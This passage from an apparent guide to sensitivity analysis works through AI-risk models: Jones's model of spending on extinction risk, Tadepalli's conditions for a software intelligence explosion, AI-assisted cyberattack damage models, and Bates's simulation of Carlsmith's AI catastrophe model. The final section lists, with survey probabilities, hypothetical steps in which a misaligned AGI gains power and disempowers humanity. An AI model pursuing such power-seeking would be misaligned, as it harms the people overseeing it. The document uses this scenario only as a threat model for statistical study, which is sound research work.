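*Economic evaluation of the Liverpool heart failure virtual ward model* has a chart of this kind for a scheme that cares for heart patients at home. It shows the effect of raising and lowering four inputs by 15% each, and none of the bars cross the break-even line. The paper concludes that uncertainty in those inputs has no bearing on whether the scheme saves money. That conclusion is too strong unless the inputs are accurate to within 15%. The same test would find no cruxes in Jones's model either, because effectiveness,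 the easiest one to reach, has to fall by 70%.

The table of Jones's one-at-a-time results is in tornado order, longest bar first. The bars for δ₀ and φ are both 14.9 percentage points long, followed by 11.9 for the value of life, 6.7 for T and 5.3 for effectiveness. Effectiveness comes last even though a smaller proportional change in it than in any of the other four parameters brings spending down to zero.

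The bar is short because optimal spending rises and then falls as ξ increases. Money achieves little when ξ is low, while at high ξ a modest budget removes most of the removable risk and there is no reason to spend more. Optimal spending peaks at about 15.9% when ξ is slightly below 0.5, and both ends of the bar, 7.2% and 12.5%, lie below the central result. Kozlova and Yeomans list this as a general limitation of tornado charts, which can't show a curve because they use only two values per input. Measuring the slope at the central point would be even more misleading here, because the curve is nearly flat at that point.

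A spider chart avoids the problem by drawing a line for each input through several values, with the percentage change in the input on the horizontal axis. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends often using both, since a tornado chart can summarise many inputs and a spider chart gives more detail about a few. Kozlova and Yeomans criticise spider charts for requiring every input to move by the same percentages, which is rarely realistic. In Jones's model, for example, doubling δ₀ gives a risk of 2%, still below the survey medians, but doubling ξ raises it to 1, meaning a single year's GDP would eliminate all the removable risk.

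To find cruxes, it is safer to list each input's switching value and whether it lies within that input's range, and to use the tornado chart to summarize the rest.

### Mapping two inputs against each other

The usual next step is to take the two inputs with the longest bars. In Jones's model these are δ₀ and φ, but a map of the two would add little, because only their product matters. The boundary would be the curve on which φδ₀ equals 0.118%. Effectiveness enters the model in a different way, so it makes a better partner for φ. With the other inputs at their central values, optimal spending as a share of GDP is:

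| | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.8 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 20.8% | 15.1% |
| φ = 0.5 | 0 | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| φ = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| φ = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.7% |

The second row and the third column each keep one input at its central value. The most informative cell is outside them, where both inputs are 0.2. Lowering φ alone to 0.2 leaves optimal spending at 5.9%, and lowering ξ alone to 0.2 leaves it at 7.2%. Lowering both reduces A × W to 0.54, and optimal spending falls to zero. None of the 12 published runs indicates that this would happen.

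On a finer grid, the analyst can colour each cell by its output to make a heatmap. To find a crux, though, the boundary is enough, and here it has a formula:

φ × (−ln(1 − ξ)) = 0.082.

For any spending to be worthwhile, effectiveness has to exceed 0.08 if spending can eliminate all of the risk, 0.15 if it can eliminate half, and 0.34 if it can eliminate a fifth. The switching value for ξ in the earlier table is the point on this curve at φ = 0.5.

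The analyst can add a third input by redrawing the boundary for different values of it. If the extinction risk is 0.5%, the constant doubles to 0.164, and at φ = 0.5 effectiveness must exceed 0.28. If the risk is 2%, the constant is 0.041, and at the same φ effectiveness must exceed only 0.08.

Jones publishes such a map for the model's main effectiveness parameters, showing which combinations lead to optimal spending of at least 0.5% of GDP. He says that a map with the cutoff at zero looks almost the same, as expected when spending rises so steeply. Optimal spending is low where extinction risk is low and the technology for reducing it is ineffective. A reader can plot their own estimates of the two parameters on the map and see which side of the boundary the point falls on, without accepting Jones's central values.

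### Ten million draws from the same model

Jones also samples all five inputs at random 10 million times, drawing each from a uniform distribution: 0 to 2% for δ₀, 0 to 1 for φ, 0 to 0.99 for ξ, $5 million to $15 million for the value of life and 5 to 20 years for T. He repeats this after placing some value on a future generation, and again with δ₀ ranging up to 10%.

| | Main ensemble | One future generation valued | Risk range up to 10% |
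|---|---|---|---|
| Mean optimal spending | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Draws with zero spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Draws with spending of at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Spending nothing is the best choice in a third of the main ensemble's draws, but the 12 one-at-a-time runs never put optimal spending below 5.9%. In full sweeps of single inputs, zero spending is optimal only in the bottom 12% of the ranges for φ and δ₀ and the bottom 15% of the range for ξ. The other two inputs never reach their switching values. When φ and ξ vary together, zero spending is optimal across about a quarter of the map. The remaining gap from the ensemble comes from varying the other inputs as well, because several moderately low values together can make zero spending optimal, just as one very low value can.

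The draws also confirm that the change is abrupt, since fewer than 2% of them have optimal spending above zero but below 1% of GDP. Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1% is justified in most cases is correct for these distributions, but it doesn't mean that a little spending is always worthwhile.

On the other hand, the 33.1% doesn't show which assumptions are responsible for it, or how far they have to move. The switching values of 0.118 and 0.151 are more useful to someone who wants to argue with Jones, because they are claims about mitigation that evidence could support or undermine. The 33.1% depends on the uniform distributions, under which a φ of 0.05 is as likely as a φ of 0.5.

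The mean of 8.1% is also easy to misread. Jones's conclusion describes the central assumptions about mitigation and then gives optimal spending as "more than 8% of GDP", which is close to the ensemble's mean but only about half of the 15.8% that those assumptions produce. The mean averages what would be best in each draw if society knew the inputs before deciding. A society that has to pick one share without knowing them should instead maximise its expected welfare over all the draws, which gives about 12% of GDP with T held at 10 years.

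Raising the top of the risk range to 10% moves mean optimal spending from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP, the largest effect of any change Jones makes to the ensemble. The one-at-a-time results would not change, because they all start from a central risk of 1%, whatever the range. An analyst who accepts the wider range should move the central value too. At the wider range's midpoint, 5%, optimal spending is about 33% of GDP, and the switching values fall to 0.024 for φ and 0.032 for ξ.

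## Running a sampled ensemble and ranking the inputs

Jones's ten million draws show how often spending nothing is the best choice, but not which inputs are responsible. To find that out, an analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, decides which inputs depend on each other, draws values for all of them at random, runs the model on each draw, summarises the outputs, and then takes the additional step of dividing their spread among the inputs.

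Tadepalli (2026) carries out all of these steps in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He asks whether AI progress could sustain a software-driven intelligence explosion, an acceleration that keeps itself going without more computing power or human researchers.

### Two conditions for an intelligence explosion

Earlier models of this question treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can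 already do.

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of automated research labour doesn't grow.

Since ideas get harder to find, each kind of progress also has to be fast relative to the growth in research effort. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios:

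efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Both have to exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When they are above 1, each round of progress is more than enough to produce the next.

The product k × s × g_h in the second ratio is the rate at which the human-only share of research tasks shrinks. Nobody can observe that share directly, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The horizon grows at the rate g_h, and s is the fraction of that growth due to better software rather than more training compute. The tail index k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At its central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The parameter σ measures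 how easily extra output on one research task makes up for a shortage on another. When σ is low, the remaining human tasks slow research more, so their share has to shrink faster.

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | log-normal |
| Research input growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | log-normal |
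| Software share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | uniform |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | log-uniform |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | uniform |

The three growth rates are in log points per year, so 0.92 means efficiency grows by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year. At the central values, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45, so both conditions hold, though the first only barely.

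### Assigning distributions and dependence

For efficiency growth, Tadepalli combines four published estimates: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 a year. The first comes from the falling price of running AI models. It is the closest match to the model's input, so he gives it half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other three. He centres a log-normal distribution on the weighted average, 0.92, and sets its width by averaging the uncertainty within each source.

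This method leaves out the disagreement between the sources. The lowest estimate, 0.09, carries a sixth of the weight, but the distribution puts almost no probability near it. An alternative is to pick a source for each draw, with probability equal to its weight, and then draw from that source's distribution. About a sixth of the draws would then fall near 0.09. The efficiency condition would hold in about 57% of draws, almost the same as Tadepalli's 56%, because the low estimate would no longer lower the centre of the other draws.

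Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because, he argues, they come from unrelated data sources. But quantities from unrelated sources can still be correlated. He calculates s from an estimate of algorithmic progress, and faster algorithmic progress would presumably raise efficiency growth too. Leaving out this link can't change the result much. Including it would change how often the efficiency and capability conditions hold together, but not how often each holds, which is 56% of draws for efficiency and 85% for capability. Both conditions must therefore hold together in 41% to 56% of draws.

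Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent. They say this is rarely justified, since the AI capabilities that help with one step of an attack tend to improve along with those that help with the next. Estimating every correlation is laborious, because six inputs form 15 pairs and ten form 45. If the analyst can't find a common driver to include in the model, they can use a copula to join the separately chosen distributions with a specified amount of correlation.

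### The results of 200,000 draws

| | Central result | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median for capability returns is well below the central result, mainly because the central values of k and σ lie above the medians of their distributions.

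The 49% is a share of draws from distributions "chosen to span the published evidence", and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He thinks that data this noisy, taken from past rather than current AI development, can't support a precise probability. The model also omits labs' need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could help cause one.

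He is more confident in another result, that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. This makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck, whether or not an explosion happens. Errors in research input growth also don't affect the comparison, because g_R divides both ratios and cancels out.

### First-order and total-order Sobol indices

The first-order Sobol index of an input xᵢ is the expected share of the output's variance that would vanish if one knew xᵢ exactly:

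Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

Here E[y | xᵢ] is the average output over all draws with a given value of xᵢ. The more this average varies with xᵢ, the higher the index.

The total-order index also counts every interaction that involves xᵢ. Writing x₋ᵢ for all the inputs except xᵢ, it is

Tᵢ = E[Var(y | x₋ᵢ)] / Var(y),

the share of variance that would remain, on average, if one knew every other input exactly. According to Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators*, analysts use first-order indices to rank inputs and total-order indices to find the ones that hardly matter. An input with a total-order index near zero can safely be fixed at a single value.

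Tadepalli's output is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if not. The variance of such an output is p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones, so here it is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. His first-order indices are:

| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.45 |
| Research input growth | 0.11 |
| Tail index | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.02 |
| Software share | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | 0.00 |

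While all the inputs are uncertain, the outcome has a probability close to 50%. Learning the exact rate of efficiency growth would, on average, reduce the variance to that of an event with a probability of 84%. Tadepalli concludes that measuring efficiency progress better is the most valuable step towards knowing whether an explosion is plausible. The index for this input is high partly because existing measurements are poor, and the estimates he combines differ by a factor of 13.

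The six indices sum to 0.61, so interactions account for the other 0.39 of the variance. Much of this interaction arises because the output is whether efficiency returns, g_ν/g_R, exceed 1, and the effect of each input on that result depends on the other. Efficiency growth (g_ν) of 1.0 is enough if research inputs (g_R) grow at 0.8, but not if they grow at 1.1. If the capability condition fails, no amount of efficiency growth is enough. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency returns are ln g_ν − ln g_R, so the two inputs don't interact, and efficiency growth accounts for about 85% of the variance.

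Tadepalli doesn't publish total-order indices, but the one for efficiency growth can be calculated from his other figures. Learning the values of the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance, and the remaining 76% is, by definition, the total-order index of efficiency growth.

Fixing the four capability inputs (k, s, g_h and σ) at their central values would be a mistake, even though their indices add up to only 0.05. Knowing efficiency growth and research input growth exactly would settle the efficiency condition, but the capability condition would still fail in about an eighth of the draws where the efficiency condition holds. This leaves roughly a quarter of the original variance, so the four inputs as a group have a total-order index of about 0.25. Fixing them would raise the share of draws with an explosion from 49% to 56%.

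### The pick-freeze estimator

An analyst can calculate a first-order index directly from its definition. The analyst fixes xᵢ at one value, runs the model many times with the other inputs redrawn, averages the outputs, and repeats this for many values of xᵢ. With 1,000 values of each input and 1,000 runs for each value, six inputs would take six million runs.

The pick-freeze method, which Tadepalli uses, takes far fewer because it compares pairs of runs that have some input values in common:

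1. Draw a table A of random inputs, with N rows and one column per input. Draw a second table B independently.
2. For each input i, make a hybrid table by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the hybrids.
4. For the first-order index, compare B with hybrid i. Matching rows have only xᵢ in common, so their outputs are related only through xᵢ. The index is the covariance of the two sets of outputs divided by the variance of the output.
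5. For the total-order index, compare A with hybrid i. Matching rows differ only in xᵢ. The index is half the average squared difference between their outputs, again divided by the variance.

Suppose one row of A has efficiency growth of 1.3 and research input growth of 0.8, the matching row of B has 0.6 and 0.7, and the capability condition holds throughout. The row of A gives an explosion because 1.3 / 0.8 is above 1. The hybrid row for efficiency growth combines 0.6 from B with 0.8 from A and gives no explosion, so redrawing this one input changes the outcome. Like the hybrid row, the row of B gives no explosion.

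When the output is yes or no, the indices can be converted into how often two runs give different outcomes. Two independent draws from Tadepalli's model disagree about half the time. A total-order index of 0.76 means that redrawing efficiency growth alone flips the outcome in 38% of rows. A first-order index of 0.45 means that two draws sharing only their value for efficiency growth agree about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for independent draws.

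Estimating all the first-order and total-order indices for n inputs takes (n + 2)N runs, as *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains. With six inputs and N = 1,000 rows, that is 8,000 runs. Pick-freeze needs its own set of runs and can't reuse earlier ones, a limitation that *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) aims to avoid. An analyst with only an ordinary ensemble can get a rougher first-order index by sorting the draws by xᵢ, cutting them into perhaps 50 equal groups, and dividing the variance of the groups' average outputs by the total output variance.

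A thousand runs may still be too few. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) tested several methods on a ten-input model of how materials deform under stress. Pick-freeze estimates from nearly 1,000 runs in total had relatively large uncertainty. Francom and Nachtsheim got much better estimates by using 1,000 runs to train an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the model, and calculating the indices from that. The results matched those of another method that used two million runs of the model itself. A model made of a few equations, like Tadepalli's, can be run a million times quickly, so it doesn't need an emulator. An emulator is more useful for a takeoff simulation or an agent-based model that takes minutes per run.

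### Correlation, Sobol indices and Borgonovo's delta

The simplest way to rank inputs is to calculate the correlation between each input and the output. This works with any ordinary ensemble, and the sign of the correlation shows whether raising the input raises or lowers the output, which Sobol indices and Borgonovo's delta do not. If the output is a weighted sum of independent inputs, the squared correlation equals the first-order Sobol index. A rank correlation uses the order of the values instead of the values themselves, so it also works for curved relationships that only rise or only fall.

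Correlations can be misleading when the output rises and then falls as an input increases. In Jones's model, optimal spending rises and then falls as mitigation becomes more effective. If effectiveness varies evenly from 0 to 0.99 and every other input stays at its central value, effectiveness causes all of the variation in spending, so its Sobol index is 1. Its correlation with spending is only about 0.5, and its rank correlation is about 0.3. Squaring the first figure would attribute less than a third of the variation to effectiveness. Correlations can also be misleading when inputs depend on each other, because an input that has no effect on the output can still be correlated with it through another input.

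Sobol indices account for nonlinear effects and interactions, but they measure importance only by variance. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that they are less appropriate when the analyst cares about the median, the tail or particular quantiles. For example, an input that widens the spread of outcomes without changing their average has a first-order index of zero. When the output is a quantity such as annual damage in dollars, a few extreme draws can account for most of the variance, so the indices mainly reflect what causes the extremes. Taking the logarithm of the damage before computing the indices can change the ranking. The standard indices also require independent inputs.

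Borgonovo's delta compares whole distributions instead. If f(y) is the density of the output across the ensemble and f(y | xᵢ) is its density when xᵢ is known, then

δᵢ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | xᵢ)| dy].

Delta runs from 0, when the output is independent of the input, to 1. It allows for dependent inputs, as *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) notes. It is also the same whether the analyst measures damage in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars. It may need fewer runs than Sobol indices. In a test in *Interactive Visual Analysis of Spatial Sensitivities* (2024), estimates of delta varied less than those of Sobol indices when there were few runs.

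However, deltas don't add up to 1, so there is no remainder that would reveal interactions. They are also hard to interpret on their own. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) extends delta to yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a result crosses a threshold. Delta is then the average amount by which learning the input moves the probability of a yes. For efficiency growth in Tadepalli's model, delta is about 0.3. The maximum is 0.5, because an input that completely determined the outcome would move the probability from 49% to either 0 or 100%. Delta also allows for dependence between inputs, so an input can have a high delta only because it is correlated with another.

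### Cyber-misuse models with no dominant input

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies delta to nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The paper estimates the probability of success by splitting an attack into steps, such as gaining initial access, and multiplying their probabilities.

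Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors in a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each question took the form "If an AI could solve every task in this hacking benchmark up to a certain difficulty, what would this factor be?" The experts answered with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had 50 estimates to make.

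That was too much work to repeat for the other eight models, so the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by simulating five experts. Where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%.

The team fitted a distribution to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation in which every draw took all its values from a single expert. Suppose one expert puts all four factors at twice some middle value and another puts them all at half of it. Taking one expert at a time, total damage is always either 16 times its middle value or a sixteenth of it. If the simulation instead picked an expert afresh for each factor, only one draw in eight would reach one or the other extreme, and the ensemble would hide most of the disagreement.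 Some dependence is still missing. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, acknowledge that their models don't capture how more attackers would probably make attempts if success were likelier.

Borgonovo's delta showed that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total damage, and that knowing any one of them was not enough to explain the distribution. This was true across the nine scenarios and at each level of AI capability. For comparison, four independent log-normal factors that contributed equally to the spread would each have a delta of about 0.18.

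The team also calculated Shapley values, which divide the increase in average damage due to AI, rather than the uncertainty, among the factors. If AI makes damage eight times larger and the number of attackers doubles, the number of attackers accounts for a third of the increase, because an eightfold increase is three doublings (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). A factor can therefore account for much of the increase while adding little to the uncertainty, or the reverse.

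### What to do when nothing dominates

Tadepalli's result gives researchers an obvious input to investigate first, but in the cyber models, measuring any single factor would reduce the uncertainty only modestly. If four independent factors contributed equally to the variance of total damage on a logarithmic scale, learning one exactly would narrow the standard deviation by only 13%, and learning two would narrow it by 29%. It therefore makes sense to start with whichever factor is easiest to measure, or to look for data that would inform several at once. Better records of attempted attacks, for example, could improve estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the success rate. The analyst can calculate a joint index for such a group of inputs, as Tadepalli does for his other five.

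The analyst can also check whether the experts themselves are the main source of uncertainty by treating the choice of expert as an input and calculating its index. Because each draw comes from a single expert, a very high number of attackers suggests that the draw came from a pessimist, whose other estimates are probably high too. Every factor's delta includes some of this shared information, so four similar deltas could all reflect one large disagreement between experts. If the index for the choice of expert is high, asking the experts why they disagree may be more useful than collecting data on any one factor.

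Finally, the analyst can recalculate the indices for the conclusion at stake, such as whether annual damage will exceed a regulator's limit, instead of for total damage. The ranking may change, especially if the limit is high. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, with rare catastrophes contributing much of the expected harm, and they say that asking experts for a best guess and a plausible range, as they did, doesn't capture such a tail well. Damage per attack could therefore matter far more to a conclusion about very large losses than its delta suggests.

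## What sweeps around a central point miss

In Jones's spending model, zero spending was never the best choice in the 12 one-at-a-time runs, but it was in a third of the random draws. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to argue that one-at-a-time sweeps leave most combinations of inputs untested.

### The ball inside the cube

If each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with its central value at 0.5, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of n fill an n-dimensional cube. A one-at-a-time sweep starts at the centre and moves at most 0.5 along one axis at a time. All of its runs therefore lie inside a ball that just touches the faces of the cube. None come near the corners, where several inputs are far from their central values at once.

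The ball's share of the cube's volume is

π^(n/2) / (2^n × Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function. For even n, Γ(n/2 + 1) is the factorial of n/2, so with six inputs the share is π³ / (64 × 6), or about 8%.

| Number of inputs | Ball's share of the cube |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

Even these figures are too high, as Saltelli and colleagues point out, because the runs lie only on the lines that cross at the centre of the ball. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a short article by Saltelli in UABDivulga, gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs, which a sweep would never include.

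The argument treats every combination as equally likely. If ten independent inputs are normally distributed and their ranges end two standard deviations from the centre, about 5% of draws fall inside the ball. That is still a small share, but it is 20 times the ball's share of the volume.

A large unexplored volume also matters only if the sweeps don't predict the output there. In a linear model, the effects of separate changes add up, so the sweeps determine the output everywhere, and Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for this case. The sweeps also determine the output everywhere if it is a sum of separate functions of each input, or a product of them, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

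### One run at the adverse corner

Another reply to the geometric argument applies to monotone models, in which raising a given input can move the output in only one direction, if at all. The analyst can set every input to whichever end of its range is worst for the conclusion and run the model once. No other combination within the ranges can give a worse result, so if the conclusion holds in this run, it holds for all of them, whatever the inputs' probabilities and correlations.

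In the two-input takeoff model, for example, a single run with the smallest gap and the fastest speed is enough to prove that takeoff lasts at least one year.

The reply is much weaker when the conclusion fails at the adverse corner, as it often will in a model with many inputs. The analyst then knows that the conclusion can fail but not how likely it is to fail. If ten independent inputs each have a 10% chance of falling in the worst tenth of their range, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion.

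The worst end of one input's range may also depend on another input. In Jones's model, raising the effectiveness of spending from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers optimal spending from 20.8% to 15.1% of GDP if spending can eliminate 80% of the risk. If it can eliminate only 20%, the same change raises optimal spending from 5.9% to 7.5%. An analyst who doesn't know which end of each range is worse has to run every combination of ends, which takes 1,024 runs for ten inputs. Even these runs miss the peak if the output is highest between the ends of a range, as optimal spending is when effectiveness varies.

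### Two inputs that are harmless alone

Tadepalli's capability condition for an intelligence explosion is that capability returns, k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R), are above 1. The condition is monotone in all five inputs. He doesn't publish a one-at-a-time sweep of these inputs, so the sweep below and the calculations after it are new, based on his published figures. The rounded inputs give central returns of 3.47, compared with the 3.45 he reports.

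| Input moved alone | Central value | Adverse end | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| Software share, s | 0.46 | 0.31 | 2.34 |
| Research input growth, g_R | 0.86 | 1.15 | 2.59 |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 | 2.82 |

Varying one input at a time within its range never brings the returns below 1, so no bar on a tornado chart would reach that threshold. With the other inputs at their central values, k would have to fall to 0.38, well outside its range, and no value of σ in its range would be low enough. The capability condition fails in 15% of Tadepalli's draws, but an analyst who relied only on this sweep would call it safe.

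The run at the adverse corner gives returns of 0.22, so it would have warned the analyst. To find out which combinations are responsible, the analyst can map the two strongest inputs against each other and keep the other three at their central values:

| | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.415 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 3.47 |
| k = 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 2.62 |
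| k = 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.99 |
| k = 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.38 |

The top row and the last column are part of the one-at-a-time sweep, and every value in them is above 1. The condition fails in the lower left, even at k = 0.75 and σ = 0.2. Neither value is extreme, since each is between the 24th and 29th percentile of its distribution.

Setting the returns equal to 1 gives the boundary:

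k = (1 − σ) × 0.86 / (0.46 × 1.93) = 0.97 × (1 − σ).

The condition fails when k is below this line. To find the probability of that, recall that k is log-uniform between 0.52 and 1.87. For a given σ, the chance that k is too low is

ln(0.97 × (1 − σ) / 0.52) / ln(1.87 / 0.52).

This is 49% when σ is 0 and drops to zero when σ reaches 0.46. Averaging over σ, which is uniform from 0 to 0.83, gives 15.0%.

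The close match with the 15% of draws is partly luck. The map fixes the software share at 0.46, slightly below its median of 0.51. At the median, the failing region contains 11% of the probability, and variation in the other three inputs accounts for the rest of the failures.

Because the returns are a product, k and σ interact on an ordinary scale but not on a logarithmic one. Lowering σ to 0 multiplies the returns by 0.39 whatever the value of k, and lowering k to 0.52 multiplies them by 0.40 whatever the value of σ, so doing both gives 3.47 × 0.39 × 0.40, or 0.54. An analyst who knew the formula could have predicted the failure from the sweep by multiplying these factors. Subtracting the two separate reductions from 3.47 would give returns of −0.7, which is impossible.

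A sweep is more informative about the explosion as a whole. The efficiency condition barely holds at the central values, so a sweep shows that a small fall in efficiency growth would prevent an explosion.

### A central point that is off-centre

The sweep also looked reassuring because it started from favourable values. Tadepalli's central values for k and σ are at about the 72nd and 73rd percentiles of his distributions, whose medians are 0.99 and 0.415. Higher values of both raise the returns, so the centre of the sweep is further from failure than most of the draws.

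This happened because the central values and the ranges come from different evidence. For k, he gets 1.31 by fitting the lengths of METR's tasks above four hours. The low end, 0.52, comes from lowering that threshold to one hour, and the high end, 1.87, comes from a study of software developers. For σ, he takes 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model but extends the range down to 0, partly because one estimate suggests that researchers and large experiments can't replace each other at all.

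Here is how the sweep changes with the starting point:

| Central values used | Central returns | k alone at 0.52 | σ alone at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's | 3.47 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| Medians for k and σ | 1.74 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Medians for all five inputs | 1.93 | 1.02 | 1.13 |

With k and σ at their medians, k becomes a crux, because lowering it alone makes the condition fail. Setting the software share to its median too raises the returns just enough that k is no longer a crux. With the same model and ranges, an analyst could therefore report either that one input can overturn the conclusion or that none can, depending on the central point.

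A best estimate doesn't have to be the median of a range that covers all the evidence. But someone confident in 1.31 for k might want a distribution centred there, which would make the condition fail less often. Before running a sweep, it's worth calculating the percentile of each central value and explaining any that are far from the 50th.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

When a model multiplies several uncertain probabilities, most draws can fall far below the result computed from the central values, even if each central value is a fair average. Bates (2023) applied this idea to Joe Carlsmith's six-step model of AI catastrophe in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The survey behind this analysis predates today's AI systems, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the same effect can occur whenever a model multiplies probabilities elicited from experts.

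Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each step was, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
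| The AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The product of the averages is 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six questions and multiplied the answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or higher in about 5% of them. The geometric mean was 1.6%.

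A sweep around the averages would miss the high-risk cases. Raising the least likely step from 57% to 100% increases the overall risk only to 33%, and no other single step can raise it further. The overall risk reaches 50% only when several steps are likelier than average at the same time. Low risks are easier to reach, because a single answer below about 9% for the least likely step brings the total under 3%.

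A smaller example shows where the skew comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%. The average for each step is 50%, so the central run gives 12.5%. But half of the draws give less than 1%. One draw in eight has three high values and gives 73%, and these draws account for nearly three-quarters of the average.

### Independence, and which average to use

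Bates himself calls the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs. Picking each answer from a different person assumes that someone who expects alignment to be hard is no more likely than anyone else to expect a misaligned AI to seize power. If several of a person's answers depend on how controllable they think AI is, the simulations combine optimists' and pessimists' answers in ways that few respondents would accept.

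If the steps in the three-step example are perfectly correlated, all three are at 90% or all three are at 10%. Half the draws then give 73% and half give 0.1%, so the average rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Correlation can therefore make the central run too low, as well as making extreme results more common. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, which is above 18.7%, as one would expect if high answers tend to go together, but the difference could have other causes. A better check is to multiply each person's own six answers and compare the resulting distribution with the simulated one. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem in their cyber models by using one expert per draw.

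The other main dispute is over which average should guide decisions. Because the draws are independent, the simulations' mean should be close to 18.7%. The 18.7% and 1.6% figures therefore summarize much the same distribution in different ways, and the sampling hasn't shown that 18.7% is wrong.

The mean is the right summary for someone who has to act now, because if each simulated risk is a possible value of the true probability, the overall probability of catastrophe is the average of those values. A measure that cuts the risk by a tenth, whatever the true risk is, lowers the expected probability by about 1.9 percentage points. Using the geometric mean would understate that benefit, putting it at 0.16 points.

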